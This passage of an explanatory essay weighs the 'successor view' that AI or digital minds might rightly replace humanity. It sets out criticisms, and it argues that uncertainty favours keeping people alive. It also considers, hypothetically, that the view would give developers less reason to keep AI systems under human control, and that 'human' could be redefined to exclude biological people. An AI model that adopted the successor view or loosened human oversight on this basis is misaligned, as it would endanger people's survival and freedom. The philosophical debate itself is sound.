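The comparison with generations also fails for people alive now, because children usually replace their parents without killing them. Even most philosophers who think the world would be better without humans oppose killing them. People can also want humanity to continue for reasons other than loyalty to their species. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last, and much of what people value, such as their friendships, songs and jokes, would end if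 humanity did.

Landymore thinks the successor view undermines itself by treating people as expendable while giving them a vital role in the history of the universe. Those claims don't contradict each other, since people could be essential to creating their successors and expendable afterward. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, makes a more practical criticism. He says few people hold the view, but some of them have great influence, so it would be a mistake to ignore it.

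Even if digital minds matter as much as people do, that doesn't mean people should be removed. If keeping people alive takes as few resources as Greenblatt estimates, a happy digital civilisation could leave people the Earth and still have nearly all the available resources. The successor view would justify removing people only if they were preventing something much better, which they could do only while they were still powerful enough.

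If the successor view were right, developers should try to create AI systems whose own lives would go well, and would have less reason to keep those systems under human control. An AI that served people perfectly but felt nothing might be a missed opportunity. If the view is wrong, an aligned AI has to value people's survival and freedom even when it could achieve more without them. Someone unsure about the view has good reason to keep people alive, because people could still create successors later, but successors might not be able to bring people back.

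Developers also need to be clear about what they mean by "human". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use the word to include any non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. A developer who used it that way could promise to prevent human extinction and still regard a world with no biological humans as a success.
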